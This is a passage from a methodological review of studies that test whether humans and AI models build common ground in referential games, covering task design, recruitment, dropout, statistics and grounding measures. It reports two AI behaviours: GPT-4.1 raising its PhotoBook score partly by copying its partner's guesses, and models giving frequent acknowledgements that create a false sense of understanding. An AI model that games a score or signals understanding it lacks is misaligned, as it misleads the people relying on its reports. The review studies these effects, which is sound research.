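In the block puzzle, every pattern uses the same four pieces, so a pair can learn to ignore the other 20. That is useful shared knowledge, but it may shorten their conversation even if they never agree on names.

**Repetitions.** PhotoBook players needed almost three minutes for the first round and about half that for the fifth, and the improvement levelled off towards the end. Four or five rounds therefore seem enough to capture most of the change in people. Extra rounds also give directors practice at describing baskets to anyone, and a new partner in the last round would help separate the effect of that practice from the effect of a pact. Imai and colleagues suspect that two of their three models scored worse in later rounds because the conversation had grown longer,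 so a model's falling score can reflect trouble with long texts rather than with grounding.

### Comparing the task families

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) give two AI models copies of the same six-by-six maze, each with about half the squares hidden. Together the copies show every square. The models must agree on each move, so they have to settle how to describe a position. In one game, one model gave the row first and the other took it to be the column. The mistake wasn't immediately obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same either way round. Davidson and colleagues also give both half-maps to a single model to check that it can solve the maze alone, and testers could use a similar check in other tasks.

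| Task | Split information | Difficulty of naming | Repetition | Outcome check | Asking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangrams (Jones and colleagues) | Only the director knows the target | Abstract, but easy to compare to people | 10 figures, 5 rounds | Correct figure or not | No |
| Baskets (Zeng and colleagues) | Only the director knows the order | High; fewer obvious comparisons | 12 baskets, 4 rounds | Share of baskets placed correctly | Yes |
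| Block puzzle (Poelitz and colleagues) | Director has the pattern, matcher the pieces | Deliberately ambiguous pieces | 4 pieces, 4 patterns | Exact match | Yes |
| PhotoBook (Haber and colleagues) | Each player sees only their own page | Everyday scenes that look alike | 5 rounds with returning photos | Correct labels, open to copying | Yes |
| Divided maze (Davidson and colleagues) | Each partner sees half the squares | Several ways to describe a position | No returning objects; one route per maze | Valid route to the goal | Yes |
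| Construction from partial views | Each director sees one side | Easy blocks, difficult positions | One structure | Match with every side | Yes, with speech and gestures |

Baskets are the best choice for studying conceptual pacts because they are difficult to name and the partners can talk freely. Tangrams are a little riskier with AI models, since Zeng and colleagues note in their later study that descriptions from old tangram experiments are probably in the training data. The block puzzle is better for studying how partners keep track of a changing work area. The maze follow-up by Shi and colleagues is less suitable for studying grounding because its agents can send only a proposed move or a set of probabilities. This prevents them from sending the whole map, but also from asking what the other meant.

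### The Distributed Partial Information Puzzle

Most of these tasks are for two partners. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026), groups of four people built a structure three units wide, deep and high from large Lego blocks. Three directors each had a picture of one side, without knowing which side it was. The builder had no picture but was the only one allowed to touch the blocks. A session ended when all three directors agreed that the structure matched their pictures, and the group succeeded if they were right.

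A small blue block is easy to name, but its position is harder to describe because it may be next to a green block from one director's side and out of sight from another's. In *CRAFT* (2026), where AI models play a version of the game, two of the nine positions on the base are hidden from every director. Extra participants also make new ways to repair misunderstandings possible. In an example from *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), one director gives an unclear instruction, the builder asks about it, and a different director clarifies it.

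Zhu and colleagues recorded 33 groups and annotated ten in detail. Nine of these took seven minutes on average, while the tenth, Group 7, took 54 minutes and failed. Annotators noted what people said about the blocks, the builder's moves, and gestures such as pointing. A program worked out the group's common ground by assuming that people believe what they see and that their actions and words show what they believe. If at least two people accepted the same statement about a block, it counted as common ground between them. Someone who expressed doubt no longer counted as accepting it, and a denial deleted the statement. This definition is looser than the usual one, because two people can accept the same statement without knowing that the other does.

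No AI model took part in the building. Instead, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-5-mini read the annotations and predicted either the state of the structure or the group's common ground. GPT-5 stepped in when GPT-5-mini left out part of an answer. Zhu and colleagues compared each prediction (A) with the reference answer (B) using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (number of items in both A and B) / (items in A + items in B)

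If a model lists four facts about the blocks, the reference lists six, and three appear in both, the score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. The table shows the averages for the nine successful groups. The first number in each cell is the average after each turn, and the second is the score at the end of the session.

| Information and prediction | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | GPT-5-mini or GPT-5 | Three rules |
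|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's moves → structure | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.38 / 0.16 | – |
| Speech, gestures and moves → structure | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.37 |
| Speech, gestures and moves → common ground (compared with the rules) | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.36 | – |

With speech and gestures added, every model predicted the final structure better but did worse turn by turn. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra information helps over a whole conversation and adds noise over a short stretch. The answer format also changed, from a grid for each side to a list of relations between blocks, so the added speech and gestures may not be the only cause of these differences.

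The common ground scores are harder to interpret because the reference answer comes from the three rules, which predicted the structure poorly. A low score means that the model's answer differs from the rules' answer, and either could be wrong. In Group 7, Qwen and GPT matched the rules perfectly. The group was so confused that it had hardly any common ground, and the models listed little or nothing. Zhu and colleagues think the models recognised that common ground was missing, which is possible, but this is only one group, and a model that always gave an empty list could score just as well there.

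In a live test, an AI model could replace the builder or a director. Each group would then need three people and would have to build several structures before the tester could see whether names stay in use.

### Whether such games are too artificial

Describing 12 baskets to a stranger is a task few people face in everyday life. Tomlin and colleagues object that simple games cover a very small part of what people talk about, and that the range of possible meanings stays fixed during play. In *Human in the Loop Learning through Grounded Interaction in Games*, a report on a 2024 workshop, Bernardi, Hockenmaier and colleagues add that real conversations often involve several people, social relationships and background noise. They leave open how to tell whether a skill a model shows in a game carries over to real applications.

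Some of the artificiality is useful. Pairing strangers and using odd objects removes most of the shared knowledge partners would otherwise start with, so the tester can see what common ground they build during the session.

The games resemble everyday tasks in which two partners know different things and can find out whether they succeeded. A caller to technical support has to identify the right cable, which the technician cannot see. A programmer and a coding agent that have read different files need to agree on what "the old parser" means. The games are much less like asking for a translation, where the request mostly determines the answer. They also differ from planning a research project, where the goal may change as the partners talk, and from emotional support, where there may be no correct outcome to check.

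Richer games are closer to ordinary conversation. In a game of Portal 2, a player told a partner who was stuck in a box to go right. They were facing each other, so the partner had to ask whose right, and then moved while saying "this way". But a realistic setting doesn't guarantee that people need to talk. Players did the easiest parts alone within seconds, and pairs with someone who already knew the game tended to finish faster.

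To check whether results from the game carry over, the tester can follow it with an everyday task that splits the information in the same way. For example, the model could have the assembly instructions for a shelf while the person has the parts. If the model keeps to agreed names for the baskets in the game but not for the shelf's brackets, the tester shouldn't generalise from the game.

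## Recruiting participants and planning the sample

A researcher has to recruit more live pairs than the analysis needs, because pairs are easy to lose. Both partners have to arrive at the same time, follow the instructions and stay to the end, and if one gives up, the researcher usually loses the other as well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), five people timed out of a two-player game, which also ended the game for their five partners.

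### From sign-up to payment

Researchers first choose where to recruit. Jones and colleagues recruited for the tangram study from their university's pool of undergraduates. Students at one university already share communal common ground, which might help human pairs for reasons unrelated to the session. Zeng and colleagues recruited for the basket study on Prolific, and their participants' mean age was 46.6.

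Poelitz and colleagues screened participants, accepting only fluent English speakers in the UK with no diagnosed language, visual or cognitive impairment. Zeng and colleagues tried three screening rules on successive batches of human pairs. Two of the rules used Prolific's approval rating, the share of a person's past work that researchers accepted.

| Screening rule | Pairs offered | Usable pairs |
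|---|---|---|
| Fluent English, located in the US | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| The same, with approval above 80% | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| The same, with 100% approval and at least 100 completed studies | 32 | 20 (63%) |

Some screening on approval seems worthwhile. The strictest rule did worse than the middle one, but the batches are small, so the difference could be due to chance. Part of the loss occurs because a human pair is usable only if both members are. If one person in five drops out or cheats, independently of the partner, 36% of human pairs fail (1 − 0.8²), compared with 20% of mixed pairs.

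The consent form should explain what the software records and whether the partner may be an AI model. If the researcher withholds anything, a debriefing at the end should reveal it.

Matching is harder for human pairs because two people have to be free at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and AI models changed strangers' opinions. The study limited recruitment to four hours a day so that enough people would be online together, but participants assigned to a human partner were still matched less often than those assigned to an AI. Jones and colleagues put everyone in a waiting room and added a random delay before the AI partner appeared. Another option is to wait until two people have arrived, then randomly either pair them with each other or pair each with an AI, so that everyone waits under the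 same conditions.

A practice round, such as the extra puzzle Poelitz and colleagues used, lets people learn the controls. It should use different objects from the main task, or partners will start agreeing on names before the first recorded round.

Attention checks do least harm before random assignment. In the first study of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 312 of 2,361 recruits failed attention and bot checks, but only 21 people dropped out after assignment. Zeng and colleagues put checks between rounds, which catches people who lose interest later. But a tiresome partner could have caused them to lose interest, so removing them may hide that effect.

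Zeng and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour, and Poelitz and colleagues paid £12.50. Basket sessions averaged an hour, with a standard deviation of 28 minutes, so a flat fee would have paid people with slow or wordy partners less per hour and given them a reason to quit. Zeng and colleagues did not pay participants who cheated but did pay their partners, which seems fair.

The researcher should set the rules for excluding people before the study begins. Jones and colleagues planned to exclude anyone whose messages averaged under ten characters or whose response times averaged under five seconds, though neither rule excluded anyone. A length rule is risky in this kind of study because pairs that have agreed on names such as "skater" and "monk" will send very short messages. If an exclusion requires judgement, someone who doesn't know the pair's experimental condition should decide. Hackenburg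 and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop human partners from pasting in chatbot text.

### When one condition loses more people

In the first tangram experiment, 59 of 168 recruits (35%) did not finish, in some cases because their partner had disconnected. Jones and colleagues don't say how many of the 59 were in each condition. The basket study's figures for usable data cover only human pairs, so readers can't compare data loss between human and mixed pairs.

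Dropout can bias a study when its conditions lose different numbers of participants, whereas equal dropout mainly makes the sample smaller. Suppose 40 pairs start in each of two conditions, and both conditions would have a 60% success rate if everyone stayed. Nobody leaves the first condition, but ten struggling pairs, who would have succeeded 30% of the time, quit the second in frustration. The remaining 30 pairs succeed 70% of the time, so the partner that frustrated people into quitting appears ten percentage points better.

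In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), dropout differed between conditions. Thirty-two people left the condition in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory, three left the one with an irrelevant AI conversation, and none left the one with a list of information. The main analysis kept everyone and assumed that the treatment had no effect on those who left. For a matching task, the equivalent is to count unfinished rounds as failures.

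*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used Lee bounds, which remove extreme results from the condition that kept more people. Two comparison groups each kept 155 of 169 people, more than the groups that studied the playbook. The researchers removed the ten highest scorers from a comparison group, then repeated the analysis without the ten lowest instead. The effect had the same direction both times, so unequal dropout alone could not have reversed it. The method assumes that a condition does not make some people more likely to leave and others less likely.

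Technical faults can also cause unequal dropout. In the second study in *Just the Facts* (2026), eight of the 26 people who dropped out left after the first request to the AI model failed. Even without failed requests, one AI condition lost 3.7% of its participants, while the others lost 1% or less. But in two of the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, dropout was lower with AI partners than with human ones.

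Exclusions after the task need the same check. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a filter removed 59% of the participants who had worked with AI and 54% of the others. The result held in a reanalysis.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) is a good model for reporting participant loss. It follows 1,082 recruits stage by stage to the 616 whose data the researchers analysed, and gives a reason for each group that left. Its test for unequal loss between conditions gave a p-value of 0.064, which is less reassuring than the paper suggests, because a result just above the usual 0.05 threshold is not evidence that the conditions lost people equally. Reporting the counts for each condition lets readers judge the difference themselves.

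### Telling people about an AI partner

Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, tested whether people put less effort into a conversation when they know their partner is a machine. Each of the 108 participants talked to Cleverbot, an early chatbot, for ten minutes. Some read its replies on a screen. Others heard them from a woman who sat facing them and repeated what she heard through a hidden earpiece. In each group, the researchers told about half the participants that a chatbot was choosing the words.

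They counted how often people started a repair, for example by asking "what do you mean?" after a confusing reply. The odds of starting one (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 41% lower among people who knew about the chatbot, and 32% lower with the screen than with the woman. When Cleverbot asked for clarification, neither factor significantly affected whether people gave it.

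The effect may be smaller with a current model, because people have more reason to ask questions of a partner that answers them properly. In Corti's fuller account, *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (2015), Cleverbot cleared up only 22% of the confusing replies that people asked about. Still, repairs are one of the things a study of common ground measures. If people in human pairs know their partner is human and people in mixed pairs know theirs is an AI, a difference in repairs could come from that knowledge rather than from anything the AI did.

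Withholding the partner's identity only partly solves this. Zeng and colleagues told recruits that the partner would be human or AI, without saying which, and Jones and colleagues just said "partner". In the first tangram experiment, 83% of people with an AI partner guessed correctly, while 12% of those with a human partner thought it was an AI. Excluding the people who guessed correctly would make the problem worse, because it would remove the most recognisable AIs from the results. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask participants to guess, since most had several conversations and the question could have changed how they behaved in later ones.

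What participants should be told about their partner depends on the claim being tested. A study of how people work with an AI assistant should tell them it is an AI, because users normally know. A study comparing human and AI partners should give everyone the same neutral instructions and, after the last round, ask them to guess which kind of partner they had. To separate the effect of what participants believe about their partner from the effect of how the partner behaves, the researcher can vary the two independently, as Corti and Gillespie did.

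### Response delay

An AI model may answer much faster than a person, or much more slowly if it reasons at length first. Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to keep the conversation moving, but this may also have made the model a weaker partner.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, expert debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. They changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show the effect of delay alone, and persuasion is a different task from grounding. But it shows that response speed and length can determine which partner looks better.

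Delay can also change what people think of a model without changing how they use it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people used the model in much the same way at every speed, but they judged its answers less thoughtful and useful after short delays, and long delays sometimes made the system seem unreliable. A researcher who compares two models should therefore give them similar delays and record the actual times. Matching human speed is useful for comparing human and AI partners, but a study of a real product should keep the product's own speed.

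### Why the pair is the unit of analysis

Messages from the same pair are not independent. A careful director tends to write clearly in every round, and an early misunderstanding can cause errors in later rounds. Counting each message as a separate result makes the sample look larger than it is and produces p-values that are too small. The two members of a human pair also affect each other, so their ratings of the session aren't independent either.

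Poelitz and colleagues accounted for repeated puzzles when they analysed success, but apparently not in every test. They compared clarifications and repairs between the two view conditions using the Mann-Whitney test, whose statistic, U, counts how often a value from one group is larger than a value from the other. With 20 pairs in each group, there are 400 comparisons, so U can't exceed 400. They report U values of 612.5 and 433, so the values compared must have come from units smaller than the pair, such as puzzles or messages.

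A researcher can average each pair's results before comparing conditions, or use a mixed-effects model, which gives every pair its own baseline. Corti and Gillespie used a mixed-effects model for 3,612 chatbot turns from 108 conversations. If the same person joins several pairs, the model needs a baseline for that person too, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis.

### How many pairs to recruit

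Suppose a researcher expects pairs to succeed in 80% of rounds in one condition and 60% in the other. The researcher wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false positive if it isn't. If all rounds were independent, each condition would need:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 81 rounds

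The 1.96 sets the false-positive risk, the 0.84 sets the power, and 0.7 is the average of the two success rates.

Rounds from the same pair are correlated, so the study needs more rounds than it would if they were independent. With m rounds per pair and a correlation of r between them, the researcher multiplies the number of independent rounds needed by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For four rounds per pair and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the study needs about 154 rounds, or 39 pairs, per condition.

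Researchers have to guess the correlation until a pilot study provides an estimate. At 0.1 the study needs 27 pairs per condition, and at 0.5 it needs 51. Extra rounds are a poor substitute for extra pairs, since even with eight rounds and a correlation of 0.3, the study needs 32 pairs per condition. If data loss leaves only 20 in 32 pairs usable, as under the strictest rule in the basket study, the researcher has to start with 63 pairs per condition to end up with 39. Two conditions of human pairs would then require 252 people.

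The puzzle study had 20 pairs in each view condition and four puzzles per pair, or 80 puzzles per condition. If the correlation between puzzles solved by the same pair was 0.3, those 80 gave only as much information as about 42 independent puzzles, and the chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 60% was about 52%. Within a single role, with ten pairs per view, the chance falls to 29%. Twenty pairs per view can detect a larger difference, such as 87% against 60%, and Poelitz and colleagues did find a significant effect of the shared view on success. They found no improvement over the four puzzles, but this is much weaker evidence, because a study this size could easily miss a moderate improvement. A researcher interested in improvement should plan the sample for that question separately, preferably by simulating the study.

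### Planning the tests in advance

A study of common ground can measure success, words, turns, shared names and several kinds of grounding act, each broken down by role and round. With 20 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 318 separate effects for human persuaders, and three appeared to beat the AI at that threshold. Chance alone would produce about 16 such results, so they rightly did not treat the three as exceptional.

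Holm's method is a simple correction for multiple tests. With three main tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. For a long exploratory list, the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Hackenburg and colleagues used it to look for differences among 14 characteristics of their participants, but did not correct their main planned comparisons, which they treated as separate questions. Leaving those uncorrected is reasonable if each comparison supports its own claim, but not if a researcher would take any one of five measures as proof of common ground. Poelitz and colleagues report many tests at 0.05 and mention no correction, so their isolated results need repeating.

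Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should specify the main outcome, the sample size, the exclusion rules and the analysis. Jones and colleagues preregistered both tangram experiments and labelled their unplanned analyses as exploratory. Zeng and colleagues changed their screening during data collection, which was sensible when only three of the first 11 pairs were usable. A plan can allow for such a change by specifying what would trigger it and whether the earlier pairs would still count.

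For others to repeat a study, the report should state:

- the exact model version, the dates of use, the reasoning setting, the full prompts, and which messages and images the model received at each turn;
- the participants' instructions word for word, including anything about the partner's identity, and what participants guessed;
- the objects, the number and order of rounds, and the feedback after each;
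- the recruitment platform, screening rules, pay and session length;
- how the software assigned conditions and matched partners, and how long people waited;
- response delays, and any limits on message length or pasting;
- the number of pairs in each condition at every stage, with the reasons for losses and exclusions;
- the unit of analysis, the within-pair correlation, and every test the researchers ran;
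- where to find the preregistration, code and transcripts, with any departures from the plan.

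## Measuring whether common ground has formed

Researchers can't observe common ground directly, so they infer it from what partners say and do. *Conversational Grounding in LLMs* (Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues, 2026) divides existing tests into those that count grounding acts, those that estimate what each partner believes, and those that check whether the partners completed their task. A pair can do well on any one of these with little common ground, so the best evidence combines measures, such as by showing that the pair uses fewer words with no loss of accuracy.

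### Accuracy and effort

Task accuracy is the share of objects that a pair gets right. The block puzzle uses a stricter exact-match rule. A pair with three of the four pieces right gets the same score as a pair with none, so the score doesn't reflect partial progress.

Any test of common ground has to measure accuracy, since partners who talk smoothly but have different baskets in mind have not understood each other. But Elizabeth and colleagues point out that accuracy alone is ambiguous, because it doesn't show how understanding developed or how much effort it took.

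Researchers usually measure that work in words and turns per round. Zeng and colleagues define a turn as everything one partner sends before the other replies, which may be several messages. They also counted messages and timed each round. The number of messages correlated so closely with the number of turns (0.96) that it added little. Time correlated less closely with words (0.51), partly because it includes reading and software delays. With an AI partner, it also includes the model's response time, so Poelitz and colleagues counted words and turns instead.

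Word counts and turn counts can give conflicting measures of effort. A model that puts a full description into one long message needs few turns but gives its partner a lot to read. Each partner's effort also needs its own figure, because a director who writes half as much hasn't saved the pair any effort if the matcher has to ask twice as many questions.

Percentages make changes easier to compare when pairs start with descriptions of very different lengths. If one pair goes from 20 words per object to 6 and another goes from 58 to 44, both have cut 14 words, but that is a 70% reduction for the first pair and 24% for the second.

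Falling effort can also mean that a participant has stopped trying. In the puzzle study, the AI director wrote less over time when it couldn't see the matcher's work, which Poelitz and colleagues attribute to a lack of grounding rather than efficiency. In the basket study, some human matchers seemed to conclude that the AI couldn't answer their questions, and stopped asking. A drop in word count is therefore good evidence of common ground only if accuracy holds steady or improves.

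The length of referring expressions is a narrower measure than total words. It counts the content words that describe an object, such as "twisted" and "handle", but not words like "the" or remarks about the procedure. Total words can fall because the partners have learned how the game works, whereas shorter referring expressions suggest that the partners need less description. However, it is difficult to decide which words describe which object.

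### Shared wording

A short expression is better evidence of a conceptual pact if its words come from the pair's earlier conversation. Zeng and colleagues measure this with relative overlap:

Relative overlap = content words shared with the last round's description / content words in the current description

Jaccard similarity, which Jones and colleagues used for tangrams, divides by all the different words in either description:

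Jaccard similarity = different words in both descriptions / different words in either description

Suppose a director says "small brown basket, twisted handle" in one round and "twisted handle basket" in the next. All three words in the second description also appear in the first, so the relative overlap is 3/3, or 1.0. The two descriptions together contain five different words and share three, so the Jaccard similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The table gives two more cases, counting only content words.

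| Last round | Current round | Content words | Relative overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small brown basket, twisted handle | twisted handle basket | 5 → 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| twisted handle basket | small brown basket, twisted handle | 3 → 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| deep round brown wicker basket, dark arched handle, thin band below rim | deep round brown wicker basket, thick dark arched handle, thin band below rim | 11 → 12 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

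Relative overlap ignores words that the director drops and penalises new ones, which suits the way people shorten names. Jaccard similarity penalises both equally, so it doesn't distinguish the first row from the second. But both measures give a high score to the third row, where the director has repeated a long description and added a word, and Jaccard similarity is much higher there than for the shortened name. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider overlap together with length. In their study, AI pairs reused at least 60% of their words from round to round, but the descriptions got no shorter.

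Both measures can also miss the moment when a pact forms. If the matcher says "oh, the pretzel" and the director calls the basket "the pretzel" in the next round, the overlap with the previous description is zero, even though the pair has started using a shared name. The overlap recovers only in the round after that.

An overlap score also depends on whose words researchers compare. In the basket study, the director never changes and the researchers extracted only the director's descriptions, so their score measures how consistent the director's wording is rather than lexical entrainment between the partners. Poelitz and colleagues compared the partners by sorting the noun phrases for puzzle pieces into those that only the person used, those that only the AI used, and those that both used. The AI also used most of the people's phrases, but most of the AI's phrases were its own, so the amount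 of overlap depends on which partner's phrases are the baseline. The number of shared phrases also fell over the puzzles, which could mean that the partners' wording was becoming less similar or that they had settled on a few names. Reporting the shared phrases as a percentage of each partner's phrases would help distinguish these explanations.

Jones and colleagues measured overlap separately for descriptions that had worked the last time and those that hadn't. Partners who learn from each other should keep a description that led to the right figure and change one that didn't. Every combination of director and matcher showed this pattern except AI directors with human matchers. A model that repeats itself regardless of the result would have high overlap in both cases, and average overlap alone would not show this fault.

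The choice of similarity formula makes little difference. In the basket data, relative overlap correlated at 0.87 with Jaccard similarity, 0.89 with ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account, and 0.82 with a measure that compares meanings. But the agreement between these measures is weak evidence that they measure common ground, since a long description repeated word for word would score highly on all four.

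### Grounding acts and ratings

Poelitz and colleagues gave every message in the puzzle study one of four labels. A presentation introduces a piece ("place the red piece at the top"), a clarification asks about it ("which red piece?"), a repair corrects a possible misunderstanding, and an acceptance treats the matter as settled ("Done. What is next?"). Shaikh and colleagues divided the acts differently in their study of chat logs. They counted a user's rewording of a request separately from a direct correction, and included "restarts", in which a user begins a new session with much the same request within 30 minutes. A count within single conversations would miss restarts, which made up about 11% of WildChat sessions. Because the lists differ, rates of "clarification" may not be comparable between studies.

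The counts are hard to interpret even with a fixed list. Grounding theory predicts that partners need fewer clarifications as they come to understand each other, but partners who have given up also ask for fewer. In the puzzle study, pairs without a shared view clarified and repaired less than pairs with one, and solved fewer puzzles.

Acceptances are just as ambiguous. Shaikh and colleagues found that language models acknowledge more often than people do, but that users also had to correct the models more. They say the acknowledgements therefore give a false sense of understanding. *Frame of Reference* points out that a model may acknowledge or clarify without storing anything it could use later. In one puzzle session, a person told the AI matcher to rotate the cream piece by 90 degrees, but the AI placed the same piece the wrong way round in the next puzzle, and the person had to repeat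 the instruction. A simple count records two repairs, although the second was necessary only because the first had not lasted. Counting only repeated repairs would measure common ground better than counting all repairs.

Partners can mean different things even when all the acts look fine. In the HCRC MapTask, a collection of recordings published in 1991, one person guides another along a route, but their maps differ slightly. The guide's map might show two parked vans and the follower's only one. The guide says to go to the parked van and the follower agrees, but they have different vans in mind.

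To find such cases, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, recorded separately what the speaker meant by each expression and what the listener took it to mean. Before filling in the listener's landmark, the labeller answers a series of yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the speaker only asking whether something exists, as in "do you have a parked van?"
2. Does the conversation contain enough evidence to tell how the listener took the expression?
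3. Did the listener deal with it without asking for a repetition or clarification?
4. Did the listener link it to a particular landmark?
5. Is that landmark missing from the listener's own map, so that the listener has to imagine it?

An expression is aligned if both partners have the same landmark in mind, misunderstood if they have different ones in mind, and pending if the matter is unsettled. Of about 13,000 expressions, 72% were aligned, 26% pending and 1.8% misunderstood. The misunderstood share was 12% for landmarks that appeared twice on one map and once on the other, and 0.2% for landmarks that were the same on both.

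False acceptance is easier to measure in a live matching task, because the software records which basket the director meant and which one the matcher moved. A researcher can count how often a matcher says "got it" and then places the wrong basket, so no labeller has to guess what anyone was thinking.

Partner ratings measure whether people felt understood, which transcripts can't show. Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how helpful their partner was, how much the partner took their perspective, how much it used their shared history, and how much it adapted to them. Zeng and colleagues used five-point ratings of capability, helpfulness, understanding and adaptability, and asked whether the collaboration had improved. In both studies, people rated human partners higher than AI partners.

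Common ground includes the belief that knowledge is shared, so these opinions are relevant. But participants give them at the end, about the whole session, so they can't show which names the pair agreed on. They may also reflect the final score, a dislike of long messages or a suspicion that the partner is an AI. A researcher could ask something more specific by showing participants a name from their own session and asking which basket their partner would pick on hearing it. The researcher could then ask the partner which basket they would pick and compare the answers.

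### When success and grounding come apart

Imai and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. They had three models each play 50 games of PhotoBook with a copy of themselves, which gave 150 self-play sessions, and compared these with recorded human games. They stopped after three rounds to keep the conversations short. Each session received four kinds of score:

- **Grounding efficiency** combines the number of correct labels, out of 18, with the words and turns the pair needed.
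- **Content alignment** is how well a description fits the photo according to CLIP, a model that compares text with images. A second version subtracts the average fit with the other photos, so that details which single out the right photo count for more.
- **Lexical adaptation** is the rate of new words when a pair describes the same photo again. It counts words that a speaker adds or replaces and ignores those the speaker drops.
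- **Human-likeness** compares the distance between AI and human dialogues with the distances inside each group, after a program has turned every dialogue into a list of numbers representing its content.

| Players | Score (max. 18) | Words per game | Turns per game | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 19 |
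| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 52 |

Every model differed from people on at least three of the four measures. GPT-4.1 was about five times as efficient as people when measured by turns alone, but it used more than twice as many words. It had the best score of the three models, but it adapted its wording least, its scores fell from round to round, and part of its score came from copying its partner's guesses. GPT-4o-mini scored lower but improved with practice, and its conversations were the most similar to human ones. Based on the final score alone, GPT-4.1 would have seemed the best at building common ground.

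How well the descriptions fitted the photos did not predict success either. People scored highest, although their descriptions fitted worst. This makes sense because "teal shirt boy" is a poor caption but a good name for someone who has already discussed the photo. A measure based on complete captions will therefore give a pair a lower score when they form a pact.

The finding that task success did not indicate grounding is convincing for these games, since copying guesses could score points without understanding. The comparison of wording is less secure. Imai and colleagues extracted the models' descriptions with rules based on regular phrases such as "Image 1 is…". In 50 rounds they checked by hand, 99% of the extracted descriptions were correct, but the rules had caught only 55% of all descriptions. The rules are probably most likely to miss short later references that don't follow the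 pattern, which are the most important ones for a study of pacts. In the human games, the players' clicks showed which photo they were discussing, so some of the difference between people and models could come from the different ways of identifying descriptions. The new-word rate also depends on word order. "Twisted handle basket" would count as containing at least one new word after "small brown basket, twisted handle", although all three words appear in the earlier description.

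### Checking labels made by language models

Most of these measures require someone to find descriptions or label messages, and researchers increasingly use a language model for this. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5 copy out the director's descriptive phrases for each basket. They checked this procedure on 80 older transcripts of human pairs, from which people had extracted 800 expressions by hand. The average ROUGE-L F1 score between the model's extractions and the human ones was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match.

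ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If the human extracted "brown basket with a twisted handle" and the model extracted "basket with a twisted handle", the series is five words long. It makes up all of the model's five words (precision 1.0) and five of the human's six (recall 0.83). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1.0 × 0.83 / 1.83 ≈ 0.91

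A score of 0.86 is good, but the test covered only conversations between people. The basket study also used GPT-5 to extract descriptions from the messages of AI directors, which were far longer. If GPT-5 extracts these descriptions less accurately, part of the measured difference between people and models will be measurement error.

Shaikh and colleagues had three people label grounding acts in 10 dialogues from each of their three collections. The labellers reached a kappa of 0.71, but only after discussing their early disagreements, many of which were about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. GPT-4o-mini's labels had an average F1 of 0.75 across the acts. Poelitz and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label the puzzle messages, citing earlier work as evidence that language models do this reliably. That evidence doesn't guarantee reliable labels here, because the labels, the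 task and the length of the messages were all different.

An overall accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most, which are those that affect one group more than the other. For example, people and an AI might both ask for clarification in 10% of their turns. If the labeller recognises 90% of the people's short questions but only 60% of the AI's, which come at the end of long messages, the study will report 9% for people and 6% for the AI, even though the true rates are equal.

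Labeling errors make rare events especially hard to count. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to apply their scheme and checked 504 expressions by hand. GPT-5 gave at least one wrong answer for 5.6% of them, mostly because it missed an acceptance that the listener had left implicit. That error rate is about three times the 1.8% rate of misunderstanding, so the number of misunderstandings is uncertain. But misunderstanding rates were 12% for duplicated landmarks and 0.2% for identical ones, a difference much too large for errors on that scale to explain easily.

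The labeller also knew more than the people it was judging. In one dialogue, the guide mistook the end of the route for its start, and the partners misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation. GPT-5 failed to notice, and Li and colleagues think this was partly because it had information from both maps and treated the contradictions as noise. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* describes a similar mistake in vision-language models, most clearly in Qwen3-VL-8B, which treated two people as having established that they meant the same landmark when it was only possible that they did. A labeller with this tendency would report common ground that had not formed.

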